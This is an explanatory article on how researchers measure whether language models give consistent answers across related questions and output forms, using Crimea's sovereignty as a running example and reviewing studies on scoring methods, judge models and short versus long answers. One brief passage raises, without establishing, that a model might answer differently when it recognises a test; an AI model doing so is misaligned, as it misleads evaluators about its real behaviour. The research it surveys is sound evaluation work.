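# Consistency of language model answers across related questions and generation modes

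## What does it mean for a language model to agree with itself?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by predicting how a given text continues. One model may answer a quiz question, draft an essay, fill in an address and write the code for a map. Researchers who study consistency examine whether those outputs agree with one another, but they have no common definition of consistency. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found that researchers tend to write a definition to suit their own study, adopt a very broad one or give none, and that some definitions contradict each other.

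A *generation mode* is the form in which a model has to respond, such as picking an option, answering in a sentence, writing an essay or producing code. A *closed question* has a fixed set of permitted answers. In *free text*, the model chooses the wording and the content. A model shows *within-model inconsistency* when its outputs cannot all be right, or when they imply different positions on the same matter.

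Crimea is a good test case because its *legal status* (who has the recognised right to the territory) differs from its *actual control* (who governs it in practice). Russia invaded the peninsula in 2014, annexed it and has governed it since. On 27 March 2014 the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity within its internationally recognised borders and called on states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. The non-binding resolution passed by 100 votes to 11 with 58 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Calling upon States Not to Recognize Changes* (2014); Russia's representative opposed it and defended the annexation as self-determination. The note on Crimea in National Geographic's *Map Policy* (June 2026 version) separates control from legal status, stating that Russia administers and controls the peninsula and that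 Ukraine maintains it is Ukrainian sovereign territory.

Suppose a user asks a model which state holds legal sovereignty over Crimea, and the model answers "Ukraine". The user then asks, in separate conversations, for a travel article, a hotel address and a map of Europe. The outputs in this table are invented.

| Request | Invented output | Set beside the answer "Ukraine" |
|---|---|---|
| Travel article | "Visitors pay in roubles and pass Russian border checks." | No conflict: the sentence describes actual control |
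| Travel article | "Crimea has lawfully belonged to Russia since 2014." | Contradiction: both outputs concern legal status |
| Hotel address | "Simferopol, Russia" | Unclear: it may be a routing instruction for the post or a claim about the country |
| Map with the title "Who governs where" | Crimea in Russia's colour | No conflict |
| Map with the title "Internationally recognised borders" | Crimea in Russia's colour | Contradiction |
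| Map of Europe with no legend | Crimea in Russia's colour | Unclear: the reader has to guess what the colours stand for |

The map without a legend is the hardest of these cases to judge, and probably the most common in practice. Natural Earth, a free dataset behind many online maps, draws borders according to who controls the territory and marks disputed areas as such. Its *Disputed boundaries policy* calls this rule "rigorous and self consistent", which is fair in that the same rule applies everywhere, but it is a rule about who governs. The results still anger people. Heiss (2025) counted nearly two dozen issues about Crimea on GitHub, where programmers report problems with the data. Part of the trouble is labelling. In *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, an opinion piece prompted by the maps that chatbots drew for him, the software engineer Dobrovolsky points out that the dataset's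 entry for Crimea has "Russia" in a field named SOVEREIGNT. Anyone who reads that field without the policy page will mistake a record of control for a statement of law. A map drawn this way without a legend does not directly contradict the answer "Ukraine", but it implies a different position, because most readers take the lines on a map of Europe to be the borders of countries.

### How a model produces an answer

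*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes how a language model generates text. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words; "preposterous" might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous". The model takes in the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An essay takes many hundreds of these steps, and each step depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just produced.

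Repeated runs can differ because of how the software picks each token. Suppose a model is continuing "Simferopol is a city in" and gives "Crimea" a probability of 50 per cent, "Ukraine" 30, "Russia" 15 and everything else 5 (invented numbers). If the software always takes the most likely token, every run continues with "Crimea". Usually, though, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about 30 runs in 100 continue with "Ukraine" and about 15 with "Russia". A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent. Variation between answers to the same prompt is called *sampling noise*. An early draw can also affect the rest of the answer, because the model continues from the token that was drawn.

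A different opening changes the probabilities of what follows. After the first line of a hotel address, "Russia" might be the most likely continuation, even in a model that answers "Ukraine" to the legal question every time. Nothing in the procedure compares a new output with outputs from other conversations. If the outputs agree, it is because training made the same content likely after very different openings.

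That training comes in stages. A *base model* has had only the first, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. If the prompt is a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers then usually train the model on human-written examples of good responses to make it behave as an assistant. Many add *preference tuning*, which makes the model more likely to give responses that people, or a model used in their place, rate higher. In the version that Chang and Bergen describe, the reward is a prediction of which response people would prefer. The tuned model still writes one token at a time, but the probabilities of the tokens have changed. Whether they change equally in every generation mode depends on what the training covers.

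### Four ways in which two outputs can be related

In the simplest case, a model agrees with itself if it gives the same answer to a question worded in different ways. "Which country does Crimea legally belong to?" and "Under international law, whose territory is Crimea?" ought to get the same answer. Novikova and colleagues call this semantic consistency and count it among the most widely used notions in the field. They distinguish tests that reword the prompt from tests that run one prompt many times, and warn that a high temperature in repeated runs can make a model look less consistent than it is. Rewording a question has to preserve its meaning, which is easy to get wrong. "Whose is Crimea?" drops the word "legally", so a model that switches its answer to "Russia" may be answering a different question.

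Questions with different meanings can still constrain one another's answers. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests models on sets of such questions, built automatically from databases of facts. A model that accepts that a golden retriever is a dog and that every dog is a mammal should also accept that a golden retriever is a mammal. It should accept exactly one of a statement and its negation. Other sets use mutually exclusive options, such as two separate places where the same thing might be. The same logic applies to Crimea. If Simferopol is in Crimea, and Crimea is legally Ukrainian, then Simferopol is legally Ukrainian. This kind of inference fails when a word changes meaning partway through. "Simferopol is in Crimea" and "Russia governs Crimea" together imply that Russia governs Simferopol, but they don't establish whose territory the city is.

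One can also keep the question the same and change the generation mode. A model might first choose between "Ukraine" and "Russia" from a list and then write an essay on who holds legal sovereignty. The *cross-mode gap* is the difference between the positions it takes in the two modes, beyond what random sampling produces. Suppose the model picks "Ukraine" in 97 of 100 runs of the closed question and in 96 of another 100, but only 70 of 100 essays name Ukraine (invented numbers). Sampling noise easily explains the difference between 97 and 96, but not the drop to 70. If the other 30 essays name Russia, the model contradicts itself. If they set out both claims without choosing, they are *evasions*, outputs that refuse, stay neutral or leave the disputed point unstated, and the gap is in how readily the model answers. Evasions take several forms, none of which the two-option list includes. The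 Oversight Board's audit of political speech, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, found refusals ranging from a short "no" without explanation to replies that cited law, policy or safety.

Consistency between generation modes matters in practice because many audits of political bias use closed questions, whose answers are easy to count. *Exploring the biases of large language models*, by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua and its partner OpenBabylon, tested 27 models on 2,803 questions about Ukraine, each with four possible answers that ranged from pro-Ukrainian to pro-Russian. But few people use a model by giving it four options to choose from. They ask for a summary, a school essay or a map. A multiple-choice score describes those outputs only if the model takes the same positions in both modes, and that needs to be tested.

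The last relation is between a stated answer and what a longer text takes for granted. "Yalta is Russia's warmest resort" makes a claim about temperature, but it also presupposes that Yalta is in Russia. A reader can dispute the temperature without noticing the presupposition. Researchers record such presuppositions as a *stance*, the position on a disputed matter that a human coder or a judge model assigns to an output. Implied positions also matter in diplomacy. The 2014 resolution asked states and international organisations to avoid even dealings that others might interpret as recognising a change in Crimea's status.

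Castillo Eslava, Mougan and colleagues asked ChatGPT in December 2022 who should own the West Bank and who had rights over it, and it summarized both sides carefully. They report in *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) that they found evidence of a stance only when they asked the general question of what the territory is, and ChatGPT used the word "occupied". They took the word to grant sovereignty to Palestine. That reads a little too much into it, since "occupied" denies Israel's title without establishing who holds it. Short labels can be hard to interpret for the same reason. In LLMpedia, an encyclopedia written by language models, the fact box of the article *Republic of Crimea (Russia)* lists "Russia" as the country, while the opening sentence uses the more cautious "administered by the Russian Federation". The two are compatible if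 the box records control, but nothing in the box shows whether it does.

A program also cannot find presuppositions just by matching phrases. The dataset *crimea sovereignty academic* sorts scholarly abstracts by how they refer to Crimea, and it treats "Crimea, Russia" as a sign of a pro-Russian stance. One abstract on international law contains the words "in its annexation of Crimea, Russia has exploited", and the dataset classifies it under Russia because "Crimea, Russia" appears there.

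### Accuracy, neutrality and change over time

A model is consistent if its outputs agree with each other, whether or not they are accurate. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) similarly distinguishes a model that contradicts itself from one that disagrees with single facts in a reference source. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia in a quiz, an essay and a map is consistent but wrong. If it gives Canberra in the quiz and Sydney in the essay, it is accurate only in the quiz, and a tester who used only the quiz would miss the error. Two outputs that contradict each other cannot both be right, so inconsistency is a sign of an error even when the tester does not know the correct answer. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

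Neutrality is also different from consistency. Castillo Eslava and colleagues call a response neutral when it doesn't side with any party to the conflict. A model could take Ukraine's side every time and be consistent without being neutral. A model could also be neutral in every mode, and therefore consistent, but fail to tell a user who asks about the law that the General Assembly had declared the referendum in Crimea invalid. Whether a neutral answer is a good one depends on the question, and a consistency score doesn't measure that.

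Stability over time concerns the same question asked at different dates. Companies replace the models behind their chatbots, so an answer that changes between versions is a difference between two models. The correct answer can also change. National Geographic's maps show who controls territory at the time of publication, so two of them may differ and both be correct. The war over Ukraine was still going on in November 2026. Dixon and Beznosiuk (2026) report in *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027* that talks in Abu Dhabi had by then produced an agreement in principle to exchange prisoners. If a later treaty changed Crimea's status, a model that kept giving its old answer would be stable but out of date.

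### What counts as a contradiction

Two answers to a factual question contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. The main difficulty is making sure that both answers are about the same thing. On 21 July 2026, Russia Matters asked five chatbots from five countries when the Russia-Ukraine war began. Four answered 2022, when the full-scale invasion began, and the Ukrainian one answered 2014, when fighting began in Crimea and the east according to Ukraine's official account. These answers came from different models, but if a single model had given both dates, it would have contradicted itself only if "the war" meant the same thing in both answers.

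A legal answer applies to a particular legal system at a particular date, so two answers contradict each other only if they concern the same system, date and facts. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) audits chatbots with 60 prompts that name no country, on topics such as legal protections against discrimination. A model that describes German law in one reply and American law in another has not contradicted itself, though it serves users badly if they cannot tell which law a reply describes. Russian law and the General Assembly's resolution give opposite answers on Crimea's status. Even so, "Crimea is Russian territory under Russian law" is compatible with "Crimea is Ukrainian territory under international law", and the two conflict only when a text drops the qualifying phrase.

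Evaluative questions ask what is good, fair or justified. There may be no agreed fact to check the answers against, but a model can still take inconsistent positions. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten pairs of opposing statements about the Russia-Ukraine war, including two pairs about Crimea. The statements in one pair are that a fair peace settlement should require Ukraine to accept Russian sovereignty over the peninsula, and that it should require Russia to accept Ukrainian sovereignty. A model cannot coherently agree with both, but it can reject both, for instance by holding that a fair settlement could leave the question open. The statements in the other pair are that Russia's historical ties give it a legitimate basis for its claim, and that Ukraine's recognised borders give Ukraine one. A model can coherently agree with both of these,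 since both countries can have some legitimate basis for their claims.

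## How is agreement between different kinds of output measured?

Researchers usually compare different kinds of output by giving them the same set of labels and measuring how often each label occurs in each generation mode. For example, to test whether a model that names Ukraine as Crimea's legal sovereign also writes about the peninsula as Ukrainian territory, a researcher can label both one-word answers and articles of several hundred words as "Ukraine", "Russia" or "evasion". Errors in assigning these labels can create a false difference between the modes or hide a real one.

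### Writing the prompts and running them

The researcher first has to choose a specific proposition that an output can affirm, deny or leave open, such as "Ukraine holds legal sovereignty over Crimea". "Crimea is Ukrainian" is too vague because it doesn't separate legal status from actual control. The researcher also needs a rule for implied positions. For example, an article that places Yalta "in southern Russia" could count as "Russia", while one that says Russia administers the city would not.

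To compare modes, a researcher writes a prompt for each one and keeps everything else the same. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 4,600 posts on X by politicians from 23 countries. It gave each post to a model with seven different prompts: five multiple-choice prompts, a request to reply to the politician, and a request to share the post with a comment. All the posts were in English or translated into English, so language could not cause a difference. Every prompt required the model to identify the post's position before giving its own. This makes the modes easier to compare, but few people on social media would ask a model to do it.

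Wording can shift the result even when the topic and the task stay the same. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared fixed templates such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" with prompts that a language model had written after seeing real user requests. The two kinds of prompt gave systematically different estimates of the same model's stance. The difference was clearest when the user was supposed to sound neutral. In those cases, the templates overstated the model's leaning towards whatever the phrase in the slot suggested. Differences in wording could also produce a gap between a model's quiz answers and its essays. Chalkidis also found that language models picked out the templated prompts far more sharply than people did. This matters if a model answers differently when it recognises a test, though the study did not establish that it does.

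Researchers have to run each prompt many times. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which removes most sampling noise but shows only one of the answers a model might give. A handful of runs can also miss less common answers. If a model answers "Russia" 5 per cent of the time and "Ukraine" otherwise, there is about a 60 per cent chance that ten runs will all produce "Ukraine".

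### Two ways to read a multiple-choice answer

If a closed question offers "A. Ukraine" and "B. Russia", the model's answer can be read in two ways. One is to let the model write its reply and extract the choice from the text. The other, *first-token probability*, compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the reply and records the more likely one as the answer. Many benchmarks use this second method because it takes a single step and gives a probability for each option. It works only if the model's reply would begin with the letter of its choice.

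*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of reading a model's answer to a multiple-choice question: the option letter with the highest probability as the first token, and the option given in the written reply. Across 414 survey questions on public issues put to six chat models, the two often differed, with mismatches in 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3 per cent for the largest. Some written replies opened with "Sure!" instead of a letter, and others were refusals. The smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of the questions, yet first-token scoring can still return an opinion for every one. Telling the models to begin with a letter reduced the mismatch in most of them but did not remove it. When the prompt contained a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method recorded "C" for about 85 per cent of the largest Llama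 2 model's answers, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

In a second study, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, asked which reading was more stable. They introduced typing errors, moved words around and shuffled the options. In three of four models the written answers changed less than the first-token answers, and in the fourth, Mistral 7B, the two were about equally stable. Mistral was also the model whose first token most often matched its text. The two studies together give these mismatch rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects:

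| Model | First token and written answer differ |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 15.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% |

Later work supports the warning about first tokens but gives less support for relying on written answers. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to a wider range of models. Neither first-token probabilities nor written answers were consistently more stable when the prompt style changed. A third method, which scores the probability of the full answer ("A. Strongly agree") instead of the letter, gave the most stable results.

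Some of the first-token error is easy to fix. First-token scoring counts a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" as "A". In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) supplied the opening words of the reply, so that the next token had to be the answer letter. Gemma 2 9B's measured score on MMLU rose from 33.9 to 72.1 per cent. Qwen 2 7B, which already answered in the right form, went from 68.9 to 69.1 per cent.

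*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an error can go unnoticed. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many readers in 100 would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. In one case the model was about to write "A", its own answer to the quoted question, and the five permitted numbers together had a probability of about five in a trillion. Rescaling those probabilities to add up to one still produces what looks like an ordinary forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts predicted correct answers no better than chance (0.49 on a measure where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1). With the opening words supplied, the figure was 0.62. Guo and colleagues advise researchers to check the permitted answers' total probability and to read what the model would have gone on to write.

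For many recent models, first-token probabilities are unavailable or unsuitable. *MORABLES* (2025) could not obtain the necessary probabilities from Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models it tested. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that a first-token probability does not measure the final answer of a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Even when probabilities are available, the written answer is better for comparison with articles because it is what a user sees. A researcher who uses first tokens may report a gap between a model's quiz answers and its articles when the mismatch is actually between the first token and the rest of the written answer.

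### Option order and forced answers

A model that always picks the first option will choose Ukraine 100 per cent of the time if Ukraine always comes first, and 50 per cent of the time if the order alternates. Real models are less extreme, but the effect can be large. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment in which models choose whom a self-driving car should spare. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed a model's decisions, often reversing its preference.

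The effect of option order depends partly on how the researcher obtains the answer. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on ten openly available models, with the options in words or letters and in normal or reversed order. It measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Among models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, the average was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the software permitted only valid options, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. With the smallest models, no method exceeded 0.34. The models were predicting how particular voters would answer, so the figures may not carry over to a model giving its own answers, but they are still a good reason to shuffle the options.

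On political tests, forcing a choice can also change the position a model appears to hold. Osman and colleagues offered "neutral" and "not sure" alongside "support" and "oppose". Researchers who don't offer such options must decide how to count replies that fit none of the choices. Oh and Demberg dropped them, which removed about a fifth of the replies in their replication. Shen and colleagues divided each one equally among all the options. If the options were two countries, a model that always refused would then look the same as one that named each country half the time.

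### Checking the coder against people

Measuring agreement also requires assigning a stance to every article. Human coders can manage a few hundred, but large studies mostly use a *judge model*, a language model that receives the text and a set of coding rules. The judge should preferably not be the model under test, because having a model classify its own articles partly measures whether it accepts its own output, a separate property known as generator-validator consistency.

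Osman and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B as the judge and had people check 35 cases. Its label was right for 31 of the 35 replies and 28 of the 35 comments. The sample is small, so 28 out of 35 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 64 to 90 per cent. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) has a stronger design. Three people rated nearly all of the same 200 responses, which were drawn evenly from ten topics and without regard to whether the judge models had agreed on them. This sampling avoids checking only the easy cases, which would make the judge look better than it is.

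People also often disagree with each other about labels. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as oppose, neutral or support, and all four agreed on only 37.5 per cent of them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated coding tasks from 14 political science studies and argues that when a judge model disagrees with a person, the model is not necessarily wrong, because human coders are often divided on the same texts. For example, an article that calls Crimea "a Black Sea peninsula with a Russian administration" may have no single correct label.

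However, the difficulty of a task may not fully explain a judge's errors. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) coded what chatbots do with a claim after a user objects to it. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a human and 0.54 between two humans, which suggests that the task is hard for everyone. But on the cases where both humans agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9 per cent of the time. This rose to 85.2 per cent when the four labels were merged into two, "keep" and "drop". The judge could evidently tell the main outcomes apart but not the finer ones, which the kappa figures alone would not have shown.

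A high correlation with human ratings can hide a consistent bias in a judge's scores. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score of three judge models had a correlation of 0.626 with human ratings of political leaning. That correlation would be the same if the judges had placed every text one point further left. If such a bias affected only the free-text scores, a comparison between modes would show a gap even where the model's answers agreed.

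### Comparing the two distributions

In an invented example, a model answers the closed question with "Ukraine" in 95 per cent of many runs and "Russia" in 5 per cent. Of 100 articles, 52 imply that Crimea is Ukrainian, 28 that it is Russian, and 20 imply neither. If the researcher excludes the 20 that imply neither, 52 of the remaining 80, or 65 per cent, imply that Crimea is Ukrainian.

A closed answer and one of the 80 articles, each drawn at random, disagree if one indicates Ukraine and the other Russia. The probability of this is 0.95 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.365. Reporting only that the two modes conflict 36.5 per cent of the time would be a mistake, because outputs in the same mode also disagree. Two random closed answers differ with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and two random articles with probability 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.455, which gives an average of 0.275. Disagreement between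 the modes exceeds this average by 0.09, which equals (0.95 − 0.65)².

Let p be the share of closed answers that name Ukraine and q the share of committed articles that imply it.

- Disagreement between modes: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq
- Average disagreement within modes: p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²
- The first minus the second: p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

The excess is zero whenever the two modes have the same distribution, however noisy they are. Two modes that each name Ukraine half of the time would disagree in half of all random pairs, even with no gap between the modes. But squaring makes gaps look small. A gap of 30 percentage points becomes 0.09 and one of 10 points becomes 0.01, so it is clearer to report the gap in points as well, with a margin of error. If the closed question ran 100 times, the gap in this example is 30 points, plus or minus about 11.

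How the researcher counts the 20 evasive articles can change the finding. If each one counts as disagreeing with any closed answer, an answer and an article agree only if both name Ukraine or both name Russia. The probability of that is 0.95 × 0.52 + 0.05 × 0.28 = 0.508, so they disagree with probability 0.492.

| Treatment of the 20 evasive articles | Articles implying Ukraine | Gap from the closed answers | Disagreement between random pairs |
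|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 65% | 30 points | 0.365 |
| Counted as disagreement | 52% | 43 points | 0.492 |

The headline figure has gone from just over a third to almost a half, although the model's text is unchanged. Researchers can leave evasions out to measure how often the model contradicts itself, provided they report the 20 per cent separately, or count them to measure how often a reader of the article would learn the answer the model gave in the quiz. But the closed question gave the model no way to evade, so part of the 0.492 is due to the list of options.

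Osman and colleagues used a more lenient rule. They combined the five multiple-choice answers into one stance if at least four agreed and none took the opposite side, then compared it with the stances of the reply and the comment. They counted a case as inconsistent if the three stances included both support and opposition, or if all three differed. Two supportive outputs and a neutral one therefore count as consistent. They excluded inconsistent cases when estimating which politicians a model supports. This is reasonable for that purpose, but the estimates then describe only the posts on which the model was fairly consistent.

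If the coders can't tell whether the 20 articles are evasive or just ambiguous, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes bounds for results that depend on ambiguous texts. A simple version for Crimea would assign all 20 articles first to Russia and then to Ukraine, giving a Ukraine share of 52 to 72 per cent and a gap of 23 to 43 points.

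The judge's errors can matter more than any of this. Suppose it recognises 75 per cent of the articles that imply Ukraine and 95 per cent of those that imply Russia (again invented). If the true Ukraine share is t, the share it labels as Ukraine will be 0.75t + 0.05(1 − t). That share was 0.65, so t is about 0.86, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 9. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction based on these two rates, estimated from human-labelled cases, and adds confidence intervals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such corrections become unstable with few labelled cases, and that a correction shared between two models can fail if the judge makes different errors on each. The same could happen with two generation modes, so the human-labelled cases should include both.

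With more than two labels, researchers use other distances between distributions. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences, and in the Crimea example with three labels it is 0.43. Ahnert and colleagues used it for votes. For ordered answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale. Shen and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon divergence because comparing only top answers would miss some changes. For example, a model that moves from 10 and 90 per cent to 40 and 60 still has the same top answer. All of these measures can miss reversals if the researcher pools many questions before comparing. A model could support only the first 50 of 100 propositions in a questionnaire and only the other 50 in essays. The pooled distributions would be identical, although the model had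 reversed its position on every proposition.

### Comparing long texts without stance labels

Some texts have no obvious list of positions to compare. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to write free-form advice to a president during a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. They compared the responses using BERTScore, which turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on its context, matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, and combines the similarities into a score. Their inconsistency measure is one minus that score, averaged over all 190 pairs among 20 responses to the same prompt. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1.

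To test the measure, they had GPT-4o mini, one of the five models, answer general questions and then alter its answers. Average inconsistency was 0.08 when words were replaced with synonyms, 0.17 when sentences were restructured, and 0.37 when the meaning changed but the form stayed the same. They therefore took 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning. All five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were inconsistent enough to indicate such differences, and GPT-4 varied most.

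The score measures how much two texts differ but doesn't show what they differ about. Two long articles that are identical except for the country after "Yalta" would probably score as near copies, while an article about beaches and another about wine could score as quite different even if both put the city in Ukraine. The score is also of little use for comparing a one-word answer with an article, because most of the article has no counterpart in the answer. It is better suited to measuring variation within a single mode. Shrivastava and colleagues used it this way and found that, in most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could produce more inconsistency than sampling did, even when the reworded prompts were run at a temperature of zero. A change of mode always involves a change of wording, so a researcher who wants to attribute a gap to the mode should also measure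 how much answers vary between paraphrases within each mode.

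## Do models agree with themselves on uncontested matters?

Language models contradict themselves about sums, dates and hotel prices as well as about politics. If a model answers the same question with Ukraine in a quiz and Russia in an essay, political training is one possible explanation. That explanation is much less convincing if the model also gets the dates of an ancient war right in a quiz and wrong in an essay. Results on uncontested matters therefore provide a baseline for the political ones.

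### Models as judges of their own answers

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce *generator-validator consistency*, the agreement between a model's answer and its later judgement of that answer. The measure compares two generation modes. The model first answers an open question as a generator, then answers a closed question about its own output as a validator.

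If consistency were measured as the share of its own answers that a model approves, a model that replies "True" to everything would score 100 per cent. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in two ways. For some tasks, they asked the generator for both correct and deliberately incorrect answers. The model counts as consistent when the validator replies "True" to an answer requested as correct, or "False" to one requested as incorrect. If half of the requests are for correct answers, a validator that always replies "True" scores 50 per cent. For the other tasks, the validator had to choose between two options in random order, so a model that always picks "A" also scores 50 per cent.

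Li and colleagues ran the tests in June 2023, so the rates are now history:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Alpaca 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 67.7% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| Changing one number so that a sum reaches a target | 66.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 50.2% |
| Keeping to a persona when the task conflicts with it | 79.6% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| Factual questions | 89.6% | 86.9% | 95.3% | 79.9% |
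| Rewriting a sentence in a given style | 92.6% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 74.6% |
| Replying harmlessly to a harmful question | – | – | – | 51.6% |
| Average | 79.1% | 77.0% | 75.8% | 59.9% |

The OpenAI models gave the same stock reply to every harmful question, so they have no score for that task. Consistency also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 agreed with itself on 95.3 per cent of factual questions but was barely above chance when it had to keep to a persona.

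A failure on this test doesn't show which step went wrong. The generator may have written a correct sum when the prompt asked for an incorrect one, or the validator may have misjudged the sum. On factual questions, consistent answers were right somewhat more often than inconsistent ones, so Li and colleagues also tried training a model on its own consistent answers.

### Asking which answers are right and which are wrong

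Models can also contradict themselves even when the generation mode stays the same. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) gave models a question with a list of candidate answers and asked in one prompt which were correct and in another which were incorrect. One question asked for the largest whole number n for which 101n² is at most 10,000, from the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. GPT-4 correctly chose 9. When asked for the incorrect options, it listed 9, 10 and 11, which contradicted its first answer and left out 7 and 8.

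Ahn and Yin score such a case by comparing the options that the model did not call incorrect with the ones it called correct. They measure the overlap with F1, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common, and subtract it from 1 to get the inconsistency score. In the example, the sets are {7, 8} and {9}, so F1 is 0 and the inconsistency score is 1, reported as 100.

Suppose GPT-4 had listed only 10 and 11 as incorrect. One of the three remaining options, {7, 8, 9}, is in {9}, and all of {9} is among them, so F1 is 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5 and the score is 50. Yet the model would only have given an incomplete list, without calling any option both right and wrong. The score therefore mixes direct contradictions with omissions, and a score of 40 doesn't mean the model contradicted itself on 40 per cent of the questions.

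GPT-4 scored 40 and Llama 3 8B scored 80, averaged over two sets of mathematics problems and one set of equations from scientific papers. Four other models scored between 60 and 75. The scores hardly changed over five runs, so sampling noise does not explain them. Rewording usually made little difference, although it raised one of Mixtral's scores by nearly ten points.

Ahn and Yin suspect that the models have trouble with negation. Models with higher inconsistency scores also tended to make more errors on a separate test of negation (a correlation of 0.67), but this is weak support because only six models were tested. Stronger evidence is that GPT-4's inconsistency score fell when the prompt included a reminder that the incorrect options are the ones that differ from the correct ones. Showing the reasoning behind each candidate answer also lowered the score. All six models date from 2024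 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models are inconsistent.

### The same fact in short and long answers

For political research, the most relevant comparison is between a fact in a short answer and the same fact in a longer text. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) made this comparison in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, using 600 topics from English Wikipedia, half from its most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. A language model wrote five factual questions on each topic and one longer request covering all five, and the researchers checked the questions and requests by hand. Sixteen small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered the questions one at a time and then, separately, the longer request, all at a temperature of zero.

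Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call a fact aligned if the model was right both times or wrong both times, so two different wrong dates count as aligned. Nearly every model had an alignment of 73 to 78 per cent, but every model was wrong both times more often than it was right both times. A second score counts a fact as 1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. Its average was negative for every model, ranging from −0.01 for the best to −0.51 for the worst.

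The two scores together give a rough estimate of the share of facts a model got right in both forms. If a is the share right in both and b the share wrong in both, the alignment is a + b and the second score is a − b. If the best model's alignment was a typical 75 per cent, it got about 37 per cent of facts right in both forms, 38 per cent wrong in both and 25 per cent right in only one. Of the facts it got right at least once, it got only about 60 per cent right in both forms. For the worst model, the same calculation gives about a third.

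In most of the mismatches, a model got a fact right in the short answer and wrong in the long one. Accuracy fell from 51.3 per cent for the first fact in the longer request to 30.1 per cent for the fifth. Accuracy was also higher after correct answers (57 per cent after four in a row) and lower after errors (24 per cent after three in a row). Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude that handling several demands at once impairs recall and that errors lead to further errors.

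Both explanations are plausible, but simpler ones also fit the data. A model that is more accurate on famous topics than on obscure ones will produce runs of right and wrong answers even if no answer affects the next, and half of these topics were chosen to be obscure. If the harder facts tended to come last, that alone would lower accuracy at later positions.

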